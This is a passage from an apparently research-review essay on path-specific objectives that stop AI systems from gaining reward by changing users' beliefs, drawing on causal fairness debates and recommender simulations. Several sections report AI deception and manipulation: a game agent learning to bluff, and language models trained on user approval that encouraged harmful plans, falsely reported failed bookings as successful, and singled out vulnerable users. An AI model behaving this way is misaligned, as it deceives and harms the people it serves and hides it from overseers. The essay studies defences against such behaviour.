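Suppose a user asks whether a mushroom is edible. Half of the mushrooms that users ask about are edible, and the assistant can tell which. Without an answer, the user thinks there is a 50% chance. If the user knows how the assistant behaves and reasons correctly, their belief after an answer is

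P(edible | answer) = P(edible) × P(answer | edible) / P(answer)

This equals the original P(edible) only if P(answer | edible) = P(answer). To keep the belief at 50%, the assistant must give each answer equally often whether the mushroom is edible or poisonous. This requirement has the same form as demographic parity, with the truth in place of race. It also leads to another lottery, because the assistant can do no better than choose its answers at random.

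A weaker requirement would hold only the average belief constant. Honest answers satisfy it, because half the users end up certain that their mushroom is edible and half certain that it is poisonous, so the average belief is still 50%. But if users believe whatever they hear, reversing every answer would satisfy it too. As in the admissions example, comparing averages over broad categories avoids the lottery but gives individuals less protection.

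A designer could also choose a more informative baseline, such as the beliefs a user would have after talking to a human expert. The assistant could then be as informative as the expert, but it would have to withhold anything the expert didn't know.

### Protecting only some beliefs

The designer could protect some beliefs and leave others open to influence. If a tutor's objective protects a student's political views but not their knowledge of mathematics, the tutor again gets more reward for a clear mathematics lesson than for a misleading one. Farquhar and colleagues' division of the world into delicate and robust parts already allows this, although someone still has to decide which beliefs to leave open.

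Leaving the path through beliefs open works for the tutor because true beliefs raise test scores. A sales assistant rewarded for purchases would also gain by giving customers false beliefs about a product. The path through a belief is therefore a good candidate to leave open only if the reward depends on the belief being true.

### Putting a price on influence

Another possibility is to give the agent a fraction k of what it gains through beliefs:

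Score(a) = Reward(a, Z(ā)) + k × [Reward(a) − Reward(a, Z(ā))]

This is the path-specific objective when k = 0, apart from a constant, and the ordinary reward when k = 1. For the tutor, a clear lesson scores 3 + 6k and a misleading one scores 3 − 2k, so the clear lesson scores higher for any k above zero. In the earlier recommender example, item H scores 3 and the manipulative item S scores 1 + 6k, so the recommender shows H as long as k is below one third. With k = 0.2, the tutor gives the clear lesson and the recommender shows H.

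However, as with the incomplete belief survey, the safe level of k depends on how many clicks manipulation would gain, which the designer may not know. If shifting the user's belief gained 60 clicks instead of 6, k would have to be below one thirtieth. Any k above zero also restores some incentive to control beliefs.

Plečko and Bareinboim's method for training fair predictors penalizes any effect that remains along a blocked path, and the penalty grows with the square of that effect. A similar penalty on belief change would discourage large changes more than small ones, whether or not they were improvements. The clear lesson corrects six of the student's answers and the misleading one makes two wrong, so the penalty for the clear lesson would be nine times as large.

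The excess loss from blocking a path may be more useful as a diagnostic. A developer could block the path through one category of beliefs at a time and record how much reward the agent loses. Blocking political beliefs should barely reduce a health assistant's reward, while blocking beliefs about symptoms might eliminate nearly all of it. A large loss could mean that the system's main purpose is to inform people, or that it had been earning its reward by manipulating them. To tell which, the developer would need evidence other than the reward, such as whether users' beliefs became more accurate.

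## Can a person's beliefs be one node in a causal graph?

A designer who protects one category of beliefs at a time assumes that each category can be a separate node, which the model can set to a chosen value while everything else responds as usual. Fairness researchers make the same assumption about race and gender. Some legal scholars and philosophers think this assumption is mistaken, and part of their argument applies to beliefs.

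### Causes and constituents

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, rejects measuring a "treatment effect of race" by comparing otherwise identical people. Kohler-Hausmann argues that the word "discrimination" both describes an action and condemns it. To decide whether the word fits, we need an account of what racial categories consist of and a moral theory of how to treat people fairly given those categories, and a difference in outcomes provides neither. This argument differs from the usual objection, which is that nobody can change a person's race.

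In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) raise a related objection to causal graphs. Every intervention in such a graph relies on modularity, the assumption that changing one mechanism leaves the others as they were. Their analogy is a graph with separate nodes for being Catholic, believing in the resurrection, accepting papal infallibility and attending Sunday Mass. If the graph is modular, we can send every Catholic to a Saturday synagogue service instead of Mass without changing what "Catholic" means or its other effects. But these beliefs and practices are part of what Catholicism is, just as hydrogen and oxygen are part of what water is. Removing a hydrogen atom from a water molecule leaves hydroxide rather than water with one property changed.

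Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think that gender works in the same way. In the Berkeley case, men's tendency to apply to mathematics departments is part of what gender means in our society. If men and women applied at equal rates, gender would mean something else. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann therefore doubt that asking how admissions would look in such a society tells us whether the actual process discriminates. They contrast gender with attached earlobes. An admissions officer who rejects people for their earlobes is irrational and perhaps unkind, but earlobes don't affect anyone's opportunities elsewhere. If schools steered children with attached earlobes away from mathematics, rejecting applicants for their earlobes would be wrong in a different way.

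The objection is about categories more than individuals. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that a particular Catholic may skip Mass, and that an experimenter could describe such a person to an employer, but they deny that doing so separates the effect of Catholicism from that of attending Mass.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, ask two questions about any claim such as "if Nora had not been Latina, she would have been admitted". What are we supposing to be different about Nora? Which possible worlds where she is not Latina are similar enough to ours to count? They want developers to publish their answers, including what they take race to be, whom they consulted about it and what is left out when race is represented as a single variable.

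### Replies from defenders of causal models

A common reply is that an experiment can change the decision-maker's perception of race rather than race itself. Nilforoshan and colleagues mention experiments that do this by changing the name on an application or masking a person's appearance. Kusner and colleagues also appeal to perceived race, but Kasirzadeh and Smart object that people disagree about what race is, so it is still unclear what the decision-maker perceives.

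*Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (Weinberger, 2023) makes a more specific criticism. An employer's perception of an applicant's race may explain the employer's decision, but it cannot explain the qualifications the applicant already had. Perceived race can therefore replace race on the direct path, but not on the path through qualifications. This seriously limits path-specific fairness, which was meant to handle both paths.

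Weinberger defends causal analysis on other grounds. In a résumé experiment, the researcher changes the applicant's name as a signal of race. The name matters only because employers take it as information about race, so the experiment tests for racial discrimination rather than a dislike of certain names. To interpret the result, we have to reason about variation in race independently of the person's other properties, but we don't have to settle what race is or whether Nora would still be Nora. Weinberger limits the defence mainly to cases where someone detects a person's race and responds to it, and accepts that wider patterns of discrimination are harder to analyse.

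Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, accept that race is inseparable from its constituents but deny that this rules out a causal model. They compare race to a colour. Suppose someone trains a bird to peck at anything red, and it pecks at a crimson object. We can say it pecked because the object was crimson or because it was red, but we would not put "crimson" and "red" in one graph and try to change the first while holding the second fixed. The two descriptions belong in separate models, linked by a rule for which shades count as red. For race, the corresponding rule specifies which social and natural features make up each category, and people can then argue about that rule openly.

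This last reply is the biggest concession to the critics. It is also the most useful for beliefs, because it shows how a designer can handle two variables when one partly consists of the other.

### Which objections apply to beliefs

The objection that nobody can change the attribute is much weaker for beliefs. People change their minds every day, and the persuasion experiments described earlier changed the opinions of thousands of people at random.

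Weinberger points out, however, that a variable may be hard to manipulate because there are too many ways to do it. A user might stop believing that their city is dangerous after reading crime statistics, giving up the news or moving to a quieter street. Each could have a different effect on what they click. An instruction to set the belief to "neutral" does not specify which change the designer means.

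The reply about perception does not carry over to beliefs. An experimenter could change a recommender's record of what a user believes, much as a researcher changes the name on a résumé. This would show whether the recommender responds to the recorded belief, but not what it gains by changing the user's actual belief.

The objection about separability also applies to beliefs, almost unchanged. Someone who prefers a newspaper for its accuracy must believe it is accurate. Someone who pays attention to crime reports because they seem important already has a belief about crime. The preference and the attention each consist partly of a belief, so a graph that puts the belief in a separate node and lets a designer adjust it independently may describe a state of mind nobody could have.

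### Trust in a source

Suppose a news site has made ten claims, and we measure a user's trust in the site by how many the user believes. Under the default recommendations, the user would believe five, not including the site's claim about an election. After a month of recommended posts, the user believes nine, including the election claim. The user visits the site once for each claim they believe, and each visit earns the recommender one point.

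The designer wants to protect the election belief but leave trust open to influence, since a site can earn trust by being good. To score the recommendations, the designer sets the election belief to its default and leaves trust at nine. But without the election claim, the user believes only eight claims. No experiment or simulation could produce this combination, because it contradicts the definition of trust.

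| What the designer holds at the default | Claims believed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 9 |
| The election belief, with trust left at 9 | Impossible | None |
| The election belief, with trust recalculated | 8 | 8 |
| Trust and all ten beliefs | 5 | 5 |

The default also scores 5, so the recommender gets credit for three extra visits if the designer recalculates trust, and for none if the designer protects trust along with all the beliefs. The data on visits cannot show which choice is right. Zanna and colleagues similarly treat the meaning of variables as a source of uncertainty separate from missing causes and undecided arrows.

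In Mossé and colleagues' terms, trust is a summary of the ten beliefs. Setting trust to eight is ambiguous, because there are 45 ways to believe eight claims out of ten. If visits depend only on the number of claims believed, all 45 have the same effect, and the designer can safely use trust as a variable. If believing the election claim leads to more visits than believing a claim about the weather, the effect of setting trust to eight depends on which eight claims the person believes, and the designer has to work with the individual beliefs.

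Real trust is more than a count because it includes an expectation about what the site will publish next, so trust today also causes beliefs tomorrow. Giving each variable a date separates out this causal influence, but today's trust still partly consists of today's beliefs.

The simplest solution is to put the whole bundle in one node. Farquhar and colleagues do this when they treat all of a user's preferences as a single delicate state. They leave loyalty open, but in their simulation it only measures how likely the user is to be active, so it avoids the problem that trust has. The drawback of a large node is that the system gets no credit for anything that passes through it, as with the tutor who gained nothing from teaching. A designer could compromise by protecting a cluster of closely connected beliefs, such as political opinions and trust in political sources, while leaving beliefs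 about algebra open. The designer would need evidence about where one cluster ends and the next begins.

### What the person would have believed otherwise

Even if the node is well defined, the designer has to choose the value it takes in the score. Fairness researchers face a similar choice when they select a reference group, and they then have to decide what a counterpart in that group is like. Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (2019) gives the example of Jamal, a Black student with a grade average of 3.7 at a mostly Black high school. His white counterpart might have the same average, or 3.9 if we adjust for the gap between Black and white students at that school. If we use the national gap, the counterpart might attend a mostly white school nearby and have a 3.82. Both gaps are real, so causal facts do not determine which one to use.

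The essay then questions whether the causal model adds anything to our moral judgments, since we need those judgments to choose the paths and will change the paths if the results don't match them. The objection has some force against using a model to prove that a decision is fair, but less against using one in a training objective, because a recommender needs a rule that it can apply to millions of choices that no person will review.

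For beliefs, the choice of reference did not affect the ranking of items H and S. But when a belief changes how attractive a particular item is, the choice of reference can determine what the user sees.

Suppose a user rates the danger of crime in their city at 50 out of 100 in January and at 60 in June, after using a recommender all spring. Several burglaries happened in the neighbourhood in that time, and the user would have heard about them and reached 60 even without the recommender. A recommender that picked videos at random from a library full of alarming ones would have raised the rating to 70. A crime video gets one click for every ten points of a user's rating, while a gardening video gets 6.5 clicks whatever the rating.

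| Baseline | Worry under the baseline | Recommender's measured influence | Crime video's score | Gardening video's score | Item shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief frozen in January | 50 | +10 | 5 | 6.5 | Gardening |
| World without the system | 60 | 0 | 6 | 6.5 | Gardening |
| Random recommender | 70 | −10 | 7 | 6.5 | Crime |

An auditor could therefore report that the recommender alarmed the user, had no effect, or calmed them down. None of the baselines gives the recommender an incentive to change the user's worry. But the random baseline leads it to show the crime video, which might actually make the user more worried.

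Each baseline has a fault. A frozen belief leaves out everything the user learned from other sources. A random recommender reflects any slant in its library, and it is not neutral even when the library is balanced. In Farquhar and colleagues' simulation, random recommendations still caused some drift in preferences because users became more interested in whatever they saw. Comparing with a world without the system comes closest to what people usually mean by influence, but that world is the hardest baseline to estimate because it depends on how the user would have spent the time.

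### Estimating a natural shift in preferences

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to estimate how preferences would change without a recommender's influence. Ideally, they would have known how a user's preferences would develop if the user could access and process all content. They approximated this with a random recommender and called the resulting changes natural preference shifts.

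The researchers tested the idea on simulated users, whose true preferences they could check. The users tended to adopt preferences that were convenient given what they expected to see. Some preferences also made users more predictable, which gave a recommender an incentive to encourage them. The researchers trained one type of recommender to maximise immediate engagement and another to maximise long-term engagement. They also trained a penalised version of each, which maximised the sum of engagement as judged by three sets of preferences: the user's preferences at the time, the user's initial preferences and the preferences the user would have had with random recommendations.

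| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate, ordinary | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, ordinary | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Immediate, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-term recommender scored best on the preferences its users ended up with and worst on both baselines. It had pushed users toward one narrow region of preferences and then given them what they now wanted. Here the two baselines rank all four recommenders in the same order, so the choice of baseline would not affect which recommender a company should deploy. The baselines do disagree about the penalised long-term recommender in the last row, whose items suited users' initial preferences better than their actual ones, but suited their natural preferences less well.

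In practice, a company sees only what it showed people and what they chose. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a model on 7,500 simulated histories of this kind and used it to predict preferences under other recommenders. The model reproduced the general pattern of natural shifts well, but its estimates for a particular recommender could be far off. For the ordinary long-term recommender, it estimated engagement under natural preferences at 2.05, when the true figure was −1.09. It still ranked both penalised long-term recommenders they compared above both ordinary ones by total score.

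These results show that the method can work when the simulated users fit its assumptions. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting that rewards manipulation, and they had to make assumptions about how preferences lead to choices. They expect real people to be more complicated, partly because beliefs about the world affect what people prefer. This separability problem makes it hard to estimate a natural shift in preferences without also estimating a natural shift in beliefs.

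### Reward functions that the AI can influence

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask which version of a person an AI system should satisfy when it can change that person. In their model, the person has a "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person evaluates outcomes. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change the person's state. Like Farquhar and colleagues' delicate state, the cognitive state doesn't require separating beliefs from preferences.

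In one of their examples, a system can expose a man named Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob would currently rate the exposure at −100, but once he believes the theories, he would rate each further exposure at +100. A system that maximises the ratings Bob gives at each step will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead, because two later gains outweigh the first loss.

Judging everything by Bob's initial reward function prevents this if he starts out as a sceptic. If he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the same rule means the system should keep him one, even though he would return to his natural state if it did nothing. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Under a baseline that follows Bob's natural development, the system is instead judged from the second step on by the reward function of a Bob who has stopped believing the theories, so it should stop showing them.

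Another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows that neither baseline rules out influence. Derek longs to be a poet but isn't pursuing it. His AI assistant could motivate him to, but he would hate being a poet. By his current preferences, which he would keep if left alone, the assistant should push him to become a poet and keep encouraging him afterward. This changes Derek's preferences, though the assistant gains nothing from the change.

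Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each could either encourage undesirable influence or make the system too cautious to be useful. The strictest objective allows a policy only if every version of the person that the system could produce would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. For Bob, only doing nothing qualifies. Planning over a shorter period doesn't reliably help, because clickbait produces reward immediately while the loss of trust comes later.

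They define influence by comparing a person with how that person would have developed under an "inaction policy". Inaction is hard to define in practice, as they acknowledge, and they recommend more caution about influence when inaction is especially hard to define. They also warn against leaving preference change out of the model, comparing this to the fairness practice of deleting a protected attribute and hoping that its influence disappears.

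### Baselines for a changing person and a changing society

More recently, *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) questions whether there is an untouched preference to use as a baseline. It reviews evidence that people form preferences partly through interaction, including being asked about them. The wording of a question, or a request to price an option instead of choosing it, can change the preference someone expresses. A survey that records a user's beliefs or preferences in January may therefore have helped create the state that the designer then freezes.

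Kanwal and Tran also divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values, which can conflict and change at different speeds. A frozen baseline might be reasonable for a user's values over a month but not for their appetite over an afternoon. Kanwal and Tran want designers to regulate how preferences develop rather than choose one state to satisfy. For example, designers could require that changes have a sound basis in knowledge and that people would endorse them on reflection. Designers could use these conditions to distinguish a good mathematics lesson from a conspiracy theory, which they cannot do with a baseline alone. But applying the conditions requires the judgments about good and bad influence that path-specific objectives were designed to avoid.

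Both of Carroll and colleagues' papers on preference change model a single user. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models a whole population and examines how alignment strength interacts with a changing environment, the structure of social connections and differences between people. Social connections make "without the system" ambiguous. If one user leaves a platform, their friends still use it and pass on what they saw there, but if everyone leaves, the friends' opinions change too. In the crime example, the user's worry might be 60 in the first case and 52 in the second, so the platform's measured influence would be 0 or 8 points. An experiment that removes the platform for a few randomly chosen users estimates only the first figure, and could show almost no influence on individuals even if the platform had shifted the opinion of the whole city.

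## Does removing the incentive to change beliefs leave beliefs alone?

American employment law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment occurs when an employer treats someone worse because of a characteristic such as race. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that applies to everyone excludes one group at a much higher rate and the employer cannot show that the job requires the rule. In Griggs v. Duke Power (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high-school education and passing scores on aptitude tests for its better jobs. A lower court had found no discriminatory purpose, but the requirements excluded far more Black workers than white ones and had not been shown to measure ability to do the jobs.

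A path-specific objective takes away an agent's reason to change what people believe, so it addresses something like disparate treatment. A change in beliefs without such a reason is more like disparate impact, and the definition of an instrumental control incentive does not cover it. Everitt and colleagues point out that even if every optimal policy affects a variable in the same way, there is no such incentive if the variable has no effect on the agent's utility.

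### Fair lending rules that lower credit scores

Fairness research shows why a rule shouldn't be judged by what it removes. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean et al., 2018) studies what happens after a bank adopts a fairness constraint. In its model, a borrower who repays earns the bank a profit and gets a higher credit score, while a borrower who defaults costs the bank money and gets a lower score. The model assumes that the bank profits only from loans that also raise the borrower's score on average. Under this assumption, a bank that only maximises profit never lowers a group's average score, but adding a fairness constraint can cause it to do so.

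Suppose a repaid loan earns the bank 1 unit and raises the borrower's score by 50 points, while a default costs the bank 4 units and lowers the score by 100 points. A disadvantaged group has 100 people: 20 safe borrowers with a 90% chance of repaying and 80 risky ones with a 50% chance. The other group has 900 people, 540 safe and 360 risky. On average, a loan to a safe borrower earns the bank 0.5 units and raises the borrower's score by 35 points. A loan to a risky borrower costs the bank 1.5 units and lowers the score by 25 points.

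Without a constraint, the bank lends only to safe borrowers, who make up 20% of the smaller group and 60% of the larger one. Demographic parity requires the bank to lend to both groups at the same rate. It then does best by lending to 60% of each group, because turning away safe borrowers in the larger group would cost it more than lending to risky borrowers in the smaller one.

| Lending rule | Loans to the disadvantaged group | Change in the group's average score |
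|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | 20 | +7 |
| Equal lending rates | 60 | −3 |

The result depends on the disadvantaged group being small. If the groups were the same size, the bank would lend to 20% of each, so the disadvantaged group would be no better off and many safe borrowers in the other group would lose their loans. Liu and colleagues prove that equalising lending rates only among people who would repay can also lower the disadvantaged group's average score. Either constraint can also help the disadvantaged group, especially if the bank underestimates how many of its members would repay.

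These constraints are statistical, but causal ones have a similar weakness. *Lookahead Counterfactual Fairness* (2024) points out that a decision can satisfy counterfactual fairness and still have bad effects later. An applicant and her counterpart in the other group could receive the same decision but respond to it differently. The paper therefore proposes requiring their later situations to be the same.

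Other researchers also target the outcome itself. Liu and colleagues suggest raising the disadvantaged group's average score as far as possible within a limit on lost profit. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents a training method that keeps the probability of producing a classifier with an unfair long-term impact below a limit the user sets. A developer who wanted a similar guarantee for beliefs would first have to say which changes in belief are harmful.

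### A recommender that changes its users

The main test of whether beliefs and preferences stay the same is a simulation from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020). At each step a user arrives, and a small neural network chooses which type of article to show. The user always becomes more interested in the topic shown, an assumption based on evidence that seeing a false news story makes it seem more accurate. Users who like what they see return more often, and those who do not gradually leave.

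The network is trained only to predict the next click, so it has no incentive to change users' interests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs 20 networks side by side and, every ten steps, replaces the least accurate fifth with copies of the most accurate fifth. A network can be accurate because it predicts well or because its earlier recommendations made its users predictable, and selection favours it in either case. Accuracy rose faster with selection, but users' interests also changed faster and further. The extra change appeared only among networks that were more than 60% accurate.

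A simpler test showed the same problem. An agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate, which loses it half a point now and gains it one point in the next round. An agent trained to consider only the present round should never cooperate. Agents almost never did with ordinary training, but they often did with population-based training and a large population. Even without population-based training, agents trained with Q-learning sometimes kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. The training procedure can therefore reintroduce an incentive that designers left out of the objective. A company that keeps whichever version of its recommender got the most clicks last month might reintroduce the incentive in the same way.

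Farquhar and colleagues used this simulation to test path-specific objectives. Their version had ten types of user and ten types of article, and they ran it for 2,000 steps with 100 random seeds. They changed the score used to choose which networks to copy, calculating it as though the recommendations had not affected users' preferences. They tried all three baselines described earlier, with random recommendations as the policy baseline.

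All three slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts without noticeably reducing accuracy, though the policy baseline did slightly better than the others. Farquhar and colleagues had left users' loyalty unprotected, and as they intended, it changed about as much as with ordinary training. Context swapping among groups of users slowed the drift at first, but it eventually led to more drift than ordinary training because it also made the networks more accurate.

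Preferences still drifted under every method, and even random recommendations caused some drift. To see why, suppose a user's interests in sport and cooking have weights of 6 and 4, and each item shown adds 0.1 to its topic's weight. After ten items on each topic, the weights are 7 and 5, so sport's share has fallen from 60% to 58%. A path-specific recommender chooses items as if the weights stayed at 6 and 4, so it shows sport all 20 times because sport gets more clicks at those weights. The real weights become 8 and 4, so catering to the user's main interest has raised its share to 67%.

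The simulation shows that a path-specific objective can reduce the drift that comes from selecting for predictable users while leaving the drift that comes from accurate recommendations. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive is not enough to protect their simulated users, because those users are not stable. The designers built the drift into the simulation, so it cannot show how much real users change.

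### When the best content is also what changes people

Some side effects are accidental and could push a user in any direction. Others are systematic, because the content that earns the most reward for legitimate reasons also tends to change people in a particular way. Farquhar and colleagues call these systematic effects "incentivised side effects" and give the example of a user who, because of their current views, finds radicalising content more interesting than anything else available.

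Such effects grow as the recommender gets better at its legitimate task. Suppose it picks the most appealing of 1,000 videos, and a video's direct appeal correlates at 0.5 with how far it shifts viewers towards some opinion. If both follow bell curves, the chosen video will be about 3.2 standard deviations above average in appeal and about 1.6 above average in how far it shifts opinion, even though the recommender ignored the shift when choosing it. With only ten videos to choose from, the shift would be about 0.8 standard deviations above average.

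*Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) shows that the correlation can also make the block fail. In its example, a mobile game matches a new player with a stronger opponent who carries an expensive weapon. The new player loses, credits the weapon for the opponent's win, and buys it. To remove the incentive for this trick, the designer predicts purchases using the player's original ranking of the weapons.

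Suppose a longsword costs $5 and a flashy mace costs $20, and the player initially knows that they are equally good. Losing to an opponent with the mace makes the player overrate it, but also teaches the player how to fight with one. The player then buys the mace, and the designer's data are consistent with two explanations of why. The last two columns of the table show the predicted purchase under each explanation if the player still ranked the weapons as equal.

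| Opponent's weapon | Actual purchase | Prediction if the ranking drives purchases | Prediction if knowledge drives purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Mace | $20 | $5 | $20 |

Every player in the data who has learned to use the mace also overrates it, so the data cannot show which explanation is right. If the system has learned that knowledge drives purchases, it will keep choosing opponents with maces, as though the designer had done nothing. Knowledge acts as a proxy for the ranking, like the unprotected variables discussed earlier. Rare exceptions may not help. If the only players who learn about the mace without overrating it are artists who buy it for its looks, the system will base its treatment of everyone on those artists.

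The researchers who had proposed this kind of block replied in the comments on the essay. They accepted the point about side effects and said they had added "instrumental" to "control incentive" to make it clearer. Armstrong answered that the danger was greater than a side effect, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose.

Another commenter described a case in which the block works. A site suggests five posts in turn, and the user leaves the first time they don't click on one. Each post about cats has a 50% chance of a click. The first post about pandas has a 40% chance, but reading it makes the user so fond of pandas that they click on every later one. Five panda posts get 2 clicks on average and five cat posts get 0.97, so an ordinary recommender shows pandas. If the recommender's calculation instead treats the user's opinion of pandas as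 unchanged, its estimate for the panda posts is only 0.66 clicks, so it shows cats.

In this case, changing the user's opinion leads to fewer clicks now but more later, and the path-specific objective doesn't count the later gain. If the first panda post had a 60% chance of a click, the panda posts would score 1.38 even with the opinion held fixed. Both recommenders would then show pandas and change the user's opinion.

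### Deception in two small games

Removing the incentive should work better against deception than against side effects, because deception is deliberate by definition. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* uses a definition by Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues, in which one agent deceives another if it intentionally causes the other's decision and the other holds a false belief that the first does not share.

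In the war game mentioned earlier, a player has a 90% chance of being strong and is otherwise weak. The opponent wants to attack only a weak player, but sees only whether the player defends or retreats. The player gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak. Since most players are strong, the opponent does best by attacking only those who retreat.

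A player who always defends earns 3 points when strong and 2 when weak, or 2.9 on average. An honest player, who retreats when weak, earns 3 points when strong and 1 when weak, or 2.8 on average. Ordinary training therefore teaches the player to bluff. The path-specific objective ignores the effect on the opponent's decision, so only the point for a suitable action counts, and the player learns to be honest.

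The experimenters compared this with shielding, which tests each new policy in every possible situation and adopts it only if it never deceives. Shielding also led to honest play in the war game. It did better than the path-specific objective in the earlier betting game, where that objective had left the players unable to learn anything. In 10% of rounds, the player who knows the answer would gain more from a wrong bet than from a correct one. Shielding prevented the lie in those rounds and kept the honest reports in the rest.

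Shielding leaves the causal path open, so the player can still gain by influencing the other's beliefs, but it may not use policies that fail the test for deception. Shielding therefore requires a precise definition of deception, a safe policy to start from and a way of checking every situation. The betting game has only six situations, but a conversation has far too many to check. The test also covers only intentional deception, so a policy that leaves someone with a false belief by accident would pass.

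### Training on users' approval

The tests of path-specific objectives described so far used simple games and small neural networks, and none used a language model. Experiments with language models show what can happen when a model is free to increase its reward by changing a user's beliefs, and how well other remedies work.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to get a thumbs-up from simulated users. Most of the experiments used Llama-3-8B, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Another language model played the users. There were four kinds of conversation:

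- In therapy conversations, users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved of encouragement.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool failed, but the user could not see the error.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and rated the chatbot more highly if they did.
- In political conversations, users approved of answers that agreed with them.

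Within a few rounds of training, the models learned to encourage harmful plans and to agree with even extreme political views. They also told users that failed bookings had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of booking. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

In another version of the therapy conversations, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from the descriptions of their characters and behaved well with everyone else. This kind of influence would be hard to see in an average. If a chatbot shifted the views of 2% of its users by 50 points on a 100-point scale, the average across all users would move by 1 point.

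Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in data from ordinary safety training had little effect, even when it made up 75% of the total. Using a separate model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some cases, but in the booking conversations the trained model stopped lying and learned to discourage people from booking instead. Standard tests for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, often showed no change in the harmful models. Neither remedy blocks a path, because the reward still depends on what users believe after reading the answer.

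A path-specific objective would probably help with the bookings. If the reward were calculated using the belief the user would have after an honest report of the error, the AI could no longer raise its reward by lying to make the user think the booking had succeeded.

Removing the incentive would probably not help with the political conversations. Those users approve of agreement because of opinions they already hold, so agreement earns the same reward when the designer fixes their opinions at the starting values. If agreement also makes people more certain, that added certainty is an incentivised side effect. Yang and Yeung's method addresses this kind of sycophancy more directly, because it limits how much a user's pressure affects the model's reports.

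Williams and colleagues chose situations in which approval was a poor guide. They acknowledge that their simulated users are not representative of real ones, but their argument requires only that a small minority of real users respond as the simulated ones do. They also cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues with real evaluators, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead people about factual and coding questions. These studies show what training can teach a model, but they do not measure how much a deployed assistant's users change their beliefs over months.

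### Judging advice after the outcome

A user's approval is easier to manipulate if they give it before finding out whether the advice was good. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore show evaluators a simulated outcome before asking for a rating. For example, a shopping assistant recommends a television, a simulated customer decides whether to buy it, and the evaluator learns whether it has the feature the customer wanted.

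The method separates two ways a customer's beliefs can affect the rating. With ordinary feedback, false claims can raise the rating by making the customer expect a good purchase. With hindsight, the rating depends on the simulated outcome instead of that expectation. The customer's beliefs still affect the outcome through what they buy. The simulation can be inaccurate, but the assistant gains nothing by trying to distort it as long as the errors do not depend on what the assistant told the customer.

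Liang and colleagues tested the method with 200 people, who each used one of two versions of a small language model to choose products in an invented shop. Utility was −1 for a product that did not meet the customer's requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible choice scored 1.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
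|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction just after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied at first, so immediate ratings would not have shown which assistant gave better advice. On average, customers of the assistant trained on immediate ratings did worse than if they had bought nothing. In one example, a model trained this way falsely claimed that two products had a particular screen resolution, while one trained with hindsight said that none of the products did.

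The benefit was much smaller on a general test of sycophancy. The original model scored 0.685 (lower is better), compared with 0.700 after training on immediate ratings and 0.667 after training on hindsight ratings.

This method resembles a path-specific objective but is not strictly one. The path from advice through beliefs and purchases to the rating stays open, so the assistant still has an incentive to influence what customers believe. In the shop, that incentive mostly favours accurate beliefs, because they lead to better purchases. This solves the problem of the tutor with nothing to gain from teaching. The block on expectations may also be incomplete, because evaluators see the conversation as well as the outcome, so a charming assistant could still affect their rating.

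Ratings given in hindsight also help only if some outcome can show users they were mistaken. A customer eventually finds out whether a television has the right resolution, but may never find out whether an opinion about immigration was mistaken. Like other kinds of later approval, these ratings are unreliable if the assistant has changed what the person values.

### Approval that does not wait for the outcome

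*MONA* takes nearly the opposite approach. It trains an AI using an overseer's approval of each step, and that approval must not depend on what actually happens afterwards. Applied strictly, this rule blocks every path from an action to later rewards, including paths through a person's beliefs.

One of the paper's experiments brings the method back to discrimination. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to decide whether to approve each loan. In the invented data, the correct decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and their nationality every time.

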